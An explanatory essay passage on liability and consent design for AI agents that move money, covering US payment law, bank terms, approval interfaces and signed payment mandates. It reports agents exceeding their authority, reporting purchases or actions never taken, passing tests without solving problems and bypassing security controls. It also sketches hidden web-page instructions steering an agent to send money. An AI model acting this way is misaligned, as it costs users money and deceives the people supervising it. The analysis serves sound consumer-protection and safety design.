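eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* lets a consumer give notice of an unauthorised transfer by phone, in person or in writing, and a letter counts from the moment they post it. The content of her notice matters more than its form. If she had told the bank only that the agent had sent too much, without withdrawing its authority, the bank could argue that Thursday's payment was her loss too.

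If a thief had stolen her login and made the same two transfers, she would have lost far less:

| Event | Her agent overspends | A thief uses her stolen login |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 3 November: $4,000 leaves | She bears $4,000 | She bears $50 |
| Wednesday 4 November: she notifies the bank | The agent's authority ends | Her liability for later transfers ends |
| Thursday 5 November: $1,000 leaves | The bank bears $1,000 | The bank bears $1,000 |
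| Her total loss | $4,000 | $50 |

The $50 cap applies if she reports the theft within two business days of learning about it. After that, the cap rises to $500. Suppose she learned of the theft on Tuesday but didn't report it until the following Monday, and the thief took the extra $1,000 on Friday. Her share would be $50 of Tuesday's loss plus Friday's $1,000, but the cap would reduce it to $500. To charge her for any of Friday's transfer, the bank would have to show that a prompt report would have prevented it.

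She could lose more by ignoring her statements. If the bank sent a statement on 30 November showing the theft, she would have 60 days, until 29 January 2027, to report it. She would bear the full amount of any transfers made after that date and before she told the bank, if reporting by the deadline would have prevented them.

Carelessness doesn't raise these caps. In *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (2025), Benton, a regulation specialist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, gives the example of a consumer who writes a PIN on a debit card. If a thief takes the card and the consumer reports it promptly, the consumer still owes no more than $50. The homeowner owes $4,000 even if she chose a reputable agent and gave it a clear instruction. Regulation E therefore also differs from the presumption version, because evidence that she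 delegated carefully doesn't help her against the bank.

### Is an agent a "person"?

The comments refer to family members and co-workers, and the regulation defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation. An AI agent is neither, so the homeowner might argue that the exclusion doesn't apply because she never furnished her login to a "person".

The argument would probably backfire, because the definition of an unauthorised transfer also requires that a "person other than the consumer" initiated it. If the agent is only a tool, the homeowner initiated the $4,000 transfer herself. The Ninth Circuit reasoned similarly about Perplexity's shopping assistant, though under a different statute. Treating the agent as a tool also makes revocation awkward, since there is no other person whose authority she can withdraw. But it would be strange for a bank to insist that she initiated a payment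 made the day after she phoned to forbid it.

The company that provides the agent is an organisation, so it can be a "person". If the homeowner typed her login into a service that runs on the provider's servers, she arguably furnished it to the provider. The exclusion would then apply, as it does to a co-worker, until she told the bank that the provider's transfers were no longer authorised. Someone who runs an open-source agent on a laptop and keeps the password there may not have furnished it to anyone, which supports treating the agent as a tool. On either view, the homeowner bears the $4,000 loss.

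Some bank lawyers fear the opposite result. Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, warns that banks may end up "underwriting the risk" of agents' mistakes. He imagines an agent that uses a customer's debit card to buy 260 chicken nuggets, and asks whether the customer could claim that they were fraudulently induced to share the card details by a promise that the agent would never do this. The official comments treat a transfer as unauthorised if someone obtained the access device from the consumer through fraud. That should protect a customer who gave a password to a fake agent designed to steal it. The rule is harder to apply when a genuine product makes a mistake, because fraud normally involves deliberate deceit. The customer would also have to show that they received no benefit, which could be difficult if they kept the food.

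Lande also points out that banks must correct an "incorrect" transfer, a separate kind of error. But a bank that received an instruction to send $4,000 and did so can say it made no mistake.

The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks, has warned in a letter that the usual limit on consumers' liability "may not apply when agents are involved". In a June 2026 exchange recorded in the Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026), Representative Bill Foster also worried about whether there was enough legal certainty for "when a payment goes off the rails".

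### If a hacker uses the agent's access

The homeowner has a much better case if a criminal, rather than the agent, took $4,000 after breaking into the provider's systems and copying her login. The exclusion covers only a person to whom the consumer furnished the access device, and she gave hers to the provider, not to the criminal. The transfer therefore looks unauthorised, and her loss should be $50 if she reports it promptly. Carelessness can't increase her liability, so it wouldn't help the bank to argue that she caused the problem by sharing her password.

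The outcome is less clear if the criminal never obtains the login. Suppose they hide instructions in a web page, and the agent reads the page and sends them the money. The bank could say that the transfer came from the agent she had let into her account. She could say that the criminal initiated it through the agent. Regulation E's list of definitions doesn't include "initiate", so a court would have to choose between these descriptions, and its choice would determine who bears most of the $4,000 loss.

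### What the banks changed

In mid-October 2026, several large American banks moved to stop outside agents from handling customers' money. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Citi does not let third-party agents log in to accounts or carry out transactions, although customers can still give some outside services read-only access. Bank of America said it was limiting agents' access to deposits, and JPMorgan Chase said it would block agents from client accounts. Within a week, four of the biggest American banks were blocking agents that used a customer's login, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026).

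Citi said its policy protected customers' accounts and information. Bank of America plans to keep its restriction while it works out who is liable for payments that AI authorises. It wants a human to approve money leaving an account, and it wants customers to be able to trace funds that an agent has moved. The banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. Albu notes that lenders have told regulators that agents could move idle deposits into products that pay more interest. That would cost the banks money, though many customers would benefit.

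Banks cannot easily keep out agents that log in as the customer. JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of use* require an agent to identify itself, label its traffic and answer truthfully when asked whether it is human, but an agent that ignores these rules may look like the account holder. On 22 October, Axios reported that banks had found unvetted agents in customers' accounts. Axios reporter Madison Mills said that in many cases customers had given an agent their username or password (CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*).

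Bonk (2026) reports in *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts* that sources at several banks also said agents had been acting independently of their users' instructions. This is weaker evidence because the sources work for companies that want to restrict agents, and a bank can't normally see what a customer asked an agent to do.

In November, more banks changed their terms to make customers responsible for whatever an agent does. Citi added a section to its online user agreement that cautions customers against using third-party agents. If a customer gives an agent access anyway, Citi will treat everything the agent does as authorised by the customer, even if the agent misreads instructions, does something unintended or exceeds its authority. Citi also accepts no duty to investigate when an agent's actions conflict with the customer's prompts, and makes the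 customer responsible for monitoring the agent.

JPMorgan Chase's website terms made users responsible when an agent misinterprets an instruction or exceeds its authority. PNC and Citizens later made similar changes, following JPMorgan and Bank of America, and Wells Fargo's was due to take effect on 24 November, the Korean journalist 송 (2026) reports in *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*. The banks advise customers to stop giving agents their financial details, according to Collins in *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* (2026).

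### Can a bank's terms override Regulation E?

A bank's terms can reduce a consumer's liability under Regulation E. Benton explains that they cannot make a consumer pay more for an unauthorised transfer, and that the EFTA protects consumers against waivers of their rights. Citi's new section therefore changes little when an agent overspends, and the homeowner would have borne the $4,000 without it.

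When a login leaks, the section makes the customer liable for more than the regulation does. If the login that a customer gave to an agent is "further shared, leaked, or otherwise distributed", Citi will treat whatever anyone does with it as authorised by the customer. In the case of the hacker who copied the homeowner's login, this would raise the homeowner's loss from $50 to $4,000. Citi makes an exception for applicable law in its sentence about agents' errors and overreach, but not in its sentence about leaks. A court should apply the regulation's caps regardless. The regulation also requires a bank to investigate when a consumer reports an unauthorised transfer, and Citi cannot use its terms to avoid this.

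Even an unenforceable term can save a bank money, because a customer who reads that a hacker's withdrawals were "authorized by You" may not make a claim. Regulators are reportedly looking into whether banks' policies on agents are unfair, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026).

Business customers have less protection, because Regulation E covers only accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes. Citi's agreement also applies to sole proprietors and other small businesses. If the restaurant owner gave an agent the login to the restaurant's account and the login leaked, the federal caps wouldn't apply. He would have to rely on state law and whatever he could recover from the agent's provider.

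Citi's new section doesn't apply to agents that Citi provides through its website or app, even if another company built them. If such an agent sent $4,000 instead of $200, Citi could not use the section to make the customer pay. The customer would also have a stronger claim under the rest of the agreement, in which Citi accepts liability for failing to complete a transfer in the correct amount. The distinction is defensible because Citi can test its own agents and limit what they do. But it also gives customers a reason to choose Citi's agent over a competitor's, even if the competitor's makes fewer mistakes.

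Robinhood, an investment company, lets customers open accounts specifically for AI agents. Its terms say that the user assumes "all risk for orders placed by your AI agent", as American Banker reports in *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. This is the strict version, but Robinhood also limits the damage by keeping the money in a separate account and letting the customer set a firm spending limit and shut the agent off with one tap. If the homeowner had been able to give her agent an account containing only $200, it could not have sent $4,000.

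### How credit cards differ

American credit card law treats a helper's overspending much as Regulation E does. The leading example is *Martin v. American Express*, an Alabama case from 1978. Martin gave his card to a business associate and, by his account, told him to charge no more than $500. He had also written to American Express asking it to keep the total on his account below $1,000. The bill came to about $5,300. Federal law caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50, but the court held that the cap didn't protect Martin, because he had voluntarily allowed his associate to use the card.

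The court worried that if an agreed limit were enough to trigger the cap, a dishonest cardholder could let friends run up a large bill and then say they had exceeded the limit. An issuer can hardly disprove an account of a private conversation. An instruction to an AI agent usually leaves a written record, so this worry is weaker here, at least if the issuer can trust the record. Signed payment mandates are one attempt to provide a record that issuers can trust.

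Regulation Z, which governs credit cards, still follows the same approach. Use of a card is unauthorised only if the user lacks actual, implied and apparent authority and the cardholder receives no benefit. Under the official comments, a cardholder who gives someone a card is liable when that person exceeds their authority, unless the cardholder has already told the issuer that the person may no longer use it.

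Credit cards offer more protection when the seller fails to deliver. A cardholder can dispute a charge for goods or services that the seller did not deliver as agreed, and can withhold the disputed amount while the issuer investigates. If the homeowner's agent had charged the $4,000 to a credit card, the charge would still have been authorised, but she could have disputed it because the roofer never repaired the roof. Regulation E gives her no similar right to reverse a bank transfer.

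Card companies can also offer more protection than the law requires. Benton says card networks typically promise consumers zero liability for unauthorised debit card payments, with some exclusions. American Express is extending its protections to purchases by agents through its ACE system, which is meant to check that each transaction reflects the cardholder's intent (Tearsheet's *How American Express is fixing the weak link in agentic commerce*). If American Express had a verified record of a $500 limit and refunded anything above it, a cardholder in Martin's position would get most of the money back. This would amount to the scope version of the claim, with the card company paying for overreach instead of the cardholder.

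### The right to travel on the wrong weekend

Some agent mistakes occur even when the payment is authorised and the seller delivers. Suppose a traveller gives an agent her card and asks it to book flights to Denver for the weekend of 16 January 2027. The agent buys nonrefundable tickets within her budget, but for the weekend of 9 January. The airline issues the tickets and is ready to fly her there.

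If she paid by debit card, the bank will say that she gave the agent the card and that the bank transferred the correct amount. A credit card issuer will say much the same, and she can't complain about delivery because the airline is providing the flights it sold. The airline had no way of knowing which weekend she wanted.

Her best chance is to notice quickly, because American rules generally let passengers cancel within 24 hours if they book directly with an airline at least a week before departure. It would be even better if the agent showed her the dates before paying.

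Chana Schoenberger, the editor-in-chief of American Banker, described a different failure at a panel discussion. An agent reports that it has bought a plane ticket, but it hallucinated the purchase, and the traveller finds out at the airport. If someone charged the traveller's card and issued no ticket, the traveller can dispute the charge. If there was no charge, there is no payment to dispute, and the loss is a missed trip or the price of a last-minute seat.

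The traveller with the Denver tickets could still complain to the agent's provider, whose software chose the wrong dates. But neither Regulation E nor Regulation Z requires the provider to refund her fare, and its terms may say that she is responsible for what the agent bought.

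## How should an interface ask a person to grant authority?

When the traveller's agent booked the wrong weekend, her bank could tell that she had given the agent her card, but not what she understood at the time. A user's understanding depends largely on the interface. It can ask for one broad permission at set-up, show a plan before work starts, ask before every action, ask only about risky actions, or have the user confirm a list of limits.

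### The failures that users report

The broadest evidence of what goes wrong comes from *Babysitting AI Agents*, published in October 2026. The researchers, from Georgia Tech and Microsoft, collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They drew up categories of failure from a hand-read sample, used a language model to look for categories they had missed, and then had the model label the whole collection. They counted problems with how an agent handled a task, such as acting without approval, and left out tasks that were simply beyond it. The model found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. The researchers divided these into 23 types in seven groups:

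| Group | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resource failure | 29.0% | The agent keeps running without making progress |
| Adherence failure | 26.8% | It ignores an explicit instruction |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | It reports an action that it never took |
| Autonomy boundary failure | 15.7% | It takes a serious step without asking |
| Social norm violation | 6.8% | It gives a wrong answer with great confidence |
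| Exposure of information | 2.5% | It reveals private data |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | It passes a test without solving the problem |

The shirt order would count as a violated instruction, a type that makes up 13% of the reports. Users complained more than three times as often about agents that failed to ask before a serious step (276 reports) as about agents that asked needlessly (81).

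These figures measure what people post about, not how often failures happen. The communities lean heavily towards coding, and people are more likely to write about a disaster than a nuisance. So in July and August 2026 the researchers also surveyed 73 experienced users, who read about five types of failure and rated how serious and noticeable each one was.

The failures that users considered most serious were generally the ones they expected to be hardest to notice. Bypassing a security control scored 4.24 out of 5 for seriousness, while asking for permission unnecessarily scored 1.93. Only 14 to 17 people rated each type of failure, so the individual scores are rough. But the overall pattern is a problem for any design that relies on the user to notice failures.

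The survey also asked what people would do after a failure. The most common long-term remedy was to change the instructions. People who had experienced a failure were more likely to suggest this or more checking by hand, while people who had only imagined one were more likely to suggest changing the agent's permissions. Experience may therefore lead users to rely on instructions, which are a weaker limit than permissions because they work only if the model obeys them.

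### One broad permission at set-up

When someone connects an account to an agent, they know which account it is and, if the screen is clear, what kinds of action they are allowing. They don't yet know what they will ask the agent to do. Geoffrey Fowler gave Operator his grocery logins so it could compare prices, and never thought about the payment cards saved in those accounts.

People can also grant far more authority than the wording suggests. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has traditionally asked before running commands on a user's computer, but users can write rules that let some commands run without asking. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written such a rule by June 2026. Some rules allowed every command, and many others allowed anything run through Python,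 a programming language. A Python rule permits more than it appears to, because a Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that bypasses the permission prompts.

Someone who writes a rule allowing an agent to run Python has consented to something, but the rule is weak evidence that they accepted the loss of a database, especially if the interface never explained what the rule covered.

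### A plan before the work starts

A plan tells the user much more, because it covers a particular task and lists the steps the agent means to take, but people may not be able to judge it well. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people recruited online and an assistant built on GPT-3.5-turbo, a now badly outdated language model. The participants worked through six simulated tasks, including a credit card payment and a flight booking. About half could edit the assistant's plan before it began, and about half supervised each step as it worked, with four groups covering every combination.

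Three of the six plans had faults. Participants who could not edit the plans trusted the faulty ones almost as much as the sound ones. Depending on the task and group, 79% to 97% of these participants trusted a faulty plan to produce the right result, compared with 81% to 97% for a sound plan.

One of the faulty plans put two currency exchanges into a single step. The assistant could take only one action per step, so it skipped one of them. A tutorial had covered this rule, but the mistake is easy to miss in a plan that otherwise reads well. When participants could edit the plan, the success rate rose from zero to between 10% and 13%. But letting participants edit a correct plan for setting alarms cut the success rate from around 90% to between 75% and 82%.

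Approving a plan doesn't prevent mistakes in carrying it out. In one study, the plan for a trip to Japan was sound, but the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. It succeeded about 5% of the time when it carried out the steps alone and a little over 20% when participants supervised them. Agents may also depart from the expected course, such as a plan the user had approved, which happened in 11.5% of the failures reported in *Babysitting AI Agents*.

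Current models write much better plans, so these success rates would be higher today, but people may not have become better at finding the remaining faults. Anthropic says that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, which is somewhat encouraging. Those users know their own projects, though, and may reject a workable plan because they would rather do the job another way. Plan approval is probably good for catching misunderstandings of what the user wants, but much less good for catching technical flaws.

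An approved plan also helps to settle responsibility afterwards, because the user can point to any step where the agent departed from it.

### Two hundred requests

Asking before every action should produce the best-informed consent, since the user sees exactly what is about to happen. But constant requests are tiresome, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* notes that users can't start a large task and walk away if the agent keeps stopping to ask. Many users respond by approving almost everything, a habit known as approval fatigue.

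Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission requests, and Anthropic reported 97% by August 2026. The company takes this as a sign that many people click without reading. The rate is weaker evidence of this than it seems, because most requests are harmless. If 8 out of 200 requests were harmful, a reviewer who never made a mistake would still approve 96%.

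The company's own experiment is more convincing. It paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. They had no projects of their own at risk, which may have made them careless, although they knew someone was evaluating them. Anthropic published the results to promote a feature that replaces these requests, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

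Suppose a developer reviews 200 requests in a day and 8 of them are harmful, spread evenly. If the developer is as attentive as the testers, with a 17% chance of catching each harmful request among the first 50 and a 5% chance after that, the expected results are:

| Requests | Harmful | Chance of catching each | Caught on average | Passed on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 50 | 2 | 17% | 0.34 | 1.66 |
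| 51 to 200 | 6 | 5% | 0.30 | 5.70 |
| All 200 | 8 | | 0.64 | 7.36 |

On average, more than seven of the eight harmful requests get through. If the catches are independent, the developer has a 51% chance of stopping none of them (0.83² × 0.95⁶).

Fatigue explains little of this. A developer who stayed as alert as they were at the start would still let 6.64 harmful requests through. Breaks and shorter sessions would help a bit, but the larger problem is that most people miss dangerous commands even when they are fresh.

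In a dispute, the developer's 200 approvals would look like 200 informed decisions. But the provider's own records could show how rarely people catch a dangerous request, and that could count against the provider, as the company's own records did in *Benavides*.

### Does approving every purchase defeat the purpose?

ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on 13 November 2026 for Pro subscribers in the United States, requires the user to approve each purchase. In *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), OpenAI promises a security check for every purchase. The user registers a card at the start. For every order, the user sees what the agent wants to buy, the full cost and which card will be charged, and confirms with a fingerprint, Face ID or something similar (Constantin, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, 2026). The card network then issues a substitute card number, so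 neither the agent nor the shop sees the real one. The approval also creates a record of what the user allowed.

Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School who founded the company Integria AI, thinks that requiring a person to approve every purchase is a safeguard that won't last and shouldn't. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (2026), she argues that an agent that needs such approval is "a faster checkout button, not an agent". She would have people approve the instruction they give the agent instead of each transaction.

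An agent that asks for approval before paying still saves its user most of the work, because finding the right shirt takes much longer than pressing a thumb to a phone. Most people would also approve purchases far less often than a developer approves a coding agent's commands, perhaps three times a week rather than 200 times a day. By the time the agent is ready to pay, it can show the exact item and price, which the user may not have been able to specify at the start.

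The value of an approval depends on what the approval screen shows. Wagman imagines an agent that books a family holiday within a $5,000 budget but chooses nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. A screen that showed the dates and "no refunds" in large type would probably prevent the flight mistake, while one that showed only "4 flights, $1,900" would not. Wagman's own proposal also keeps some approvals, since one of her suggested conditions is "nothing nonrefundable without asking me".

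*OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that OpenAI plans to let users approve purchases in advance, within limits such as an amount, a category or a period, so that it no longer has to ask about every one. Visa, which worked on the wallet, also expects users to be asked less often over time. Its executive Jack Forestell said in June that most purchases would need a person's approval at first, as Fortune (2026) reported. In remarks quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*, he said that after a user has approved a thousand purchases, the agent might ask, "Do you want me to just not check?"

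A thousand approvals would be a good reason to accept the offer if the user had read the requests. If the user had stopped reading after the first fifty, the approvals would provide very little evidence about whether the agent can be trusted.

### Asking only about risky actions

Anthropic addresses approval fatigue with auto mode, which became the default for Claude Code's individual and team plans in August 2026. According to Anthropic, the agent can read files and edit the current project without asking. A second model checks every other action against a list of dangerous actions and what the user has asked for. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user about actions one by one.

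This system blocked 89% of the planted commands in the experiment. At that rate, fewer than one of the eight harmful requests in the example would get through on average.

Under this design, the user knows little about individual actions, only that the provider's software should stop the dangerous ones. They don't know exactly which actions it will stop, and it can miss some that it should. Anthropic tested an early version on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, and it missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that the company examined, the checking model had correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the model treated this as permission for a force-push, which can overwrite other people's work. The company advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes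 changes to infrastructure themselves.

Users could in theory set their own threshold by giving the agent only safe jobs and doing the risky ones by hand. In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) looked for this habit by giving 73 students 16 tasks in a web application for managing posts and users. The tasks included viewing a role, editing a profile and deleting an account. One group worked by hand, another could also use an AI assistant, and a third was told to use the assistant as much as possible.

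The students with an assistant did not avoid using it for destructive tasks. They sent it an average of 0.39 messages per deletion and 0.25 per update, though the differences between types of task were not statistically significant. About half the variation in use came from differences between people, and even telling students to rely on the assistant raised its use only modestly. Those students clicked much less than students working by hand but finished no faster.

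Deleting an invented user from a test application isn't very frightening, so the students may behave differently with their own data. We also can't tell from message counts whether they were more careful when they delegated a deletion. Dizon and colleagues accept that this part of the result is inconclusive, but they sensibly advise designers to put previews, confirmations and an undo function into the agent's own path rather than count on users to hold back.

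A provider that sets the threshold for asking the user's approval takes on more of the responsibility. If the software classes an action as safe and carries it out without asking, the user has no chance to refuse it.

### A better screen for the shirt

A form listing the agent's limits lets the user approve the instruction without reading every action. The agent turns the request into a short list of what it may and may not do, and the user corrects or confirms it. Software outside the model can then enforce many of the limits. Visa's planned system for ChatGPT includes spending limits and a rule that the agent can use a card only at merchants OpenAI has approved, according to Global News. Wagman would add the user's priorities, the trade-offs they accept and when the agent must ask the user.

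The draft is the weak point, because an agent that has misunderstood the request will write the wrong limits. *Plan-Then-Execute* found that participants were quite willing to trust a plausible plan with a fault in it. The screen should therefore show the user's own words next to the draft and start every field the user didn't mention at its most cautious setting.

A good screen for the original shirt request might look like this:

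| Field | Entry for the shirt | Default if the user doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Your request | "Find a shirt for less than $30, but don't buy it" | The user's exact words |
| Buying | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Price | Under $30, including delivery and tax | Blank, and any limit covers the full cost |
| Shops | Any public shop website | Public pages only |
| Accounts and cards | None | None, including accounts connected earlier |
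| Ask me before | Logging in, contacting a shop or sharing my details | Anything the form doesn't allow, and silence means no |
| Other agents | May not take part | May not take part |
| Ends | When the agent reports its results, or at midnight | When the task is done, or after 24 hours |

The accounts field would have prevented the disputed order, because the agent can't use the user's earlier connection to the shop unless the user allows it for this task. The price field includes delivery because list prices can mislead, as Fowler found with his egg order.

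Each limit should also have a label showing whether the software enforces it. "Buying: blocked" would mean that the software refuses any payment the model attempts. "Price: instruction only" would mean that the model has been given the price limit but could exceed it. Users could then see which limits are firm before relying on them. The button at the bottom should read "Search only", with no "always allow" option beside it, because the interface should ask for permission for future tasks on a separate screen.

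Eight fields are too many for a $30 errand, and people would soon confirm them as automatically as they approve commands. The screen could show the request, buying, accounts and end time, and collapse the rest unless the agent proposes something other than the default. For a $5,000 holiday, it would make sense to show all eight. The interface might also offer a dry run, which *Babysitting AI Agents* recommends for important or vague tasks, so that the user can preview the whole job before the agent starts.

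If the user later decides to buy the shirt, the agent can show a second screen listing the item, size, shop, total and return terms, and ask for permission to make only that purchase.

This form would also change the argument about who should pay. If the draft wrongly read "Buying: allowed" and the user confirmed it, the user would have a weak complaint, because the line was short, prominent and next to their own words. If it read "Buying: blocked" and the agent bought the shirt anyway, the shop might still hold the user to the order, since it never saw the form. But the user would have a very strong claim against the provider, which had promised through the form to stop the purchase.

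## What can a record of consent prove?

The shop can't act on the form for the shirt search, however clear it is, if only the provider sees it. A consent record could solve this by storing what a person authorised, for which agent, when and within which limits, so that other companies can check it. Shops, card issuers and card networks don't routinely exchange this information today, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). Shops often receive an access token instead.

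### What a valid token shows

Many websites issue access tokens through OAuth, a standard that lets people give an application access to an account without sharing the password. To connect an agent to a shop, the user signs in on the shop's own page and approves a list of permissions. The shop then issues a token, which the agent presents when it uses the account. The shop checks that the token is genuine and current, and that it covers the kind of action requested.

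A successful check shows that someone logged in as the user once approved this application for this kind of access, but it shows nothing about today's task. As Luitel explains in Fortune, a token from weeks earlier could therefore still permit the shirt order after the user had ruled out buying.

This is rarely a problem for a calendar application, which does much the same thing every day. An agent's job changes with each instruction, and a permission broad enough for next month's tasks is often too broad for this afternoon's. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes the permissions in the emerging industry standards for agents as coarse. It adds that permission for one step doesn't cover the next, since an agent that may read a document isn't necessarily allowed to send it. Similarly, an agent may need to log in to see a shop's prices but have no reason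 to place an order, yet a single token can allow both.

### Adding the agent and the grant

In 2025, South and colleagues proposed a fuller system called authenticated delegation. It builds on OAuth and on OpenID Connect, a related standard that lets a website confirm who has logged in. An existing account, such as an email address or work login, identifies the user, and a separate identifier identifies the agent. The user then issues a delegation credential that names the agent and lists what it may do and in which context. A digital signature links this credential to the user's identity. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it.

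A shop that receives the credential can verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, which person the agent acts for, and whether that person permitted the action. With an ordinary token, the shop may recognise the company behind the agent but not the agent itself.

The credential can also list what the agent can't do. South and colleagues imagine an agent that uses a doctor's ordinary login to access a telemedicine portal. The agent can read text but can't process video, so it ignores a specialist's video assessment and produces an incomplete diagnosis. If the agent had used a credential that listed this limitation, the portal could have asked for a human to review the video.

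In the shirt example, whether the credential blocks the order depends on when the user issues it. If the user issued it at set-up, with permission to shop at this store, it would identify the agent better than an OAuth token does but would still allow the order. To prevent that, the user needs to issue a new credential for each task, in this case one limited to searching. South and colleagues propose a method for turning plain-language instructions into rules that software can enforce, which would make it practical to issue a credential for each task.

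### How Google's protocol records a purchase

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, applies similar ideas to shopping. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026) reports that Google has donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops authentication standards. Google published version 0.2 at the time of the donation and added support for purchases that an agent makes while the user is away.

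AP2's core specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol*, defines two types of mandate, which are digitally signed records of consent that the other parties to a purchase can check. A checkout mandate covers what the agent is buying and goes to the shop. A payment mandate covers how the user will pay and goes to the companies that handle the money, including the digital wallet or similar service that supplies the card details. Either type can be open, setting conditions for a future purchase, or closed, authorising one particular purchase.

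| Mandate | What it contains | Who signs it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open checkout | Acceptable items, quantities and shops | The user, before leaving | The shop |
| Open payment | Limits on matters such as amount, payee, card and dates | The user, before leaving | The wallet, the payment processor and sometimes the card network |
| Closed checkout | The final basket, which the shop has already signed | The user if present, otherwise the agent | The shop |
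| Closed payment | The exact amount, payee and card for that basket | The user if present, otherwise the agent | The wallet, the payment processor and sometimes the card network |

When the user is present, the shop first signs the basket, committing itself to the contents and price. The agent passes the details to what AP2 calls a trusted surface, a screen that ordinary code runs without a language model. The user looks at the basket and confirms it, for example with a fingerprint, and the software behind the screen signs both closed mandates. The wallet checks the payment mandate and releases a payment token for this purchase. The shop checks the checkout mandate against its basket, and the payment processor makes its own check. The shop and the processor then return signed receipts.

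Both mandates contain the same hash, a short code that software calculates from the signed basket. Changing one item or price would change the code, so the checks would fail if anyone attached the user's approval to a different basket.

According to AP2, a user who is present could often use an ordinary checkout page instead. Mandates are more useful when the user is away. Suppose that on Tuesday the user asks the agent to buy a particular blue shirt as soon as it costs $30 or less. The agent restates the task on the trusted screen as one blue shirt, size medium, from either of two shops, for no more than $30. The user approves, and the software signs two open mandates. They contain the agent's public key, so that other software can't use them, and they should expire as soon as the task allows.

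On Thursday the price falls to $27. The shop signs a basket, and the agent signs the closed mandates with its own key and presents the open ones as proof of what the user allowed. The shop checks that the item and its own name are on the list, and the wallet checks the amount. If the basket had come to $45, the wallet would have had to refuse. A company that doesn't recognise a condition must treat it as unmet, and the shop can then bring the user back to approve the final basket. This default is sensible because an agent could otherwise get round a limit by finding a shop whose software didn't understand it.

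The system limits items by product identifier, so nobody can authorise "a smart shirt for a wedding" until the agent has turned it into a list of specific shirts. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines the maximum amount as a whole number of cents, so $30 is written as 3000, but one of its examples gives a maximum of 100.50, apparently in dollars. A wallet whose developers followed that example might read 3000 as permission for a $3,000 shirt.

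AP2 also forbids an agent from using an open mandate for another basket until it receives a rejection for the previous one. Wallets and card networks may reject duplicates too, but they don't have to. So whether the user gets one shirt or two could depend on the provider's own code.

The original shirt request is harder for AP2 to record because the user wanted only a search, and AP2 has no mandate for a search without a purchase. AP2's rules require the shop to refuse to complete an agent's order without a checkout mandate, so the disputed order should fail. But an agent with a working login and a saved card could use the ordinary checkout, where the shop may mistake it for the customer. The missing mandate would then prove very little, because there would be no mandate whether the user had forbidden the purchase or bought the shirt themselves.

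Search-only requests are probably not rare. PYMNTS found that 56% of consumers would let an agent search for and compare products, while 37% would let it authorise payments. To be useful, a consent record must therefore be able to prove that the user refused to let the agent pay.

### A full record for the shirt

Luitel's article proposes such a record. The full version, Stuff's *An AI agent spent your money. Can anyone prove you authorised it* (2026), sets five conditions for evidence that has to hold up across several companies:

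- The record ties the user's account to a particular agent, at a particular time, for a particular task.
- It contains limits for that task.
- Every company's records of the transaction can be linked to one another.
- Someone checks the limits before each action.
- Anyone can detect later changes to the records.

A record that met these conditions for the shirt search might look like this:

| Field | Entry | What it could help to settle |
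|---|---|---|
| Task reference | A random number for this task only | Whether different companies' records concern the same task |
| User | The user's account with the provider, confirmed by fingerprint | Whose account gave the approval |
| Agent | An identifier and public key for this agent, with its software version and model | Whether the agent that reached the shop was the one the user approved |
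| Time | Tuesday 1 December 2026, 10:02 | Whether the limits came before the order |
| Purpose | "Find me a shirt for less than $30, but do not buy it" | Whether the limits match the request |
| Limits | Search shops, no purchase | Whether the order was overreach |
| Expiry | 10:17, or when the agent reports its results | Whether the agent still had authority |
| Sub-delegation (passing the task to another agent) | Not allowed | Whether another agent could take part |
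| Approval | A copy of the screen the user confirmed | What the user saw |
| Signature | The provider's, covering every field | Who issued the record and whether anyone else has changed it |

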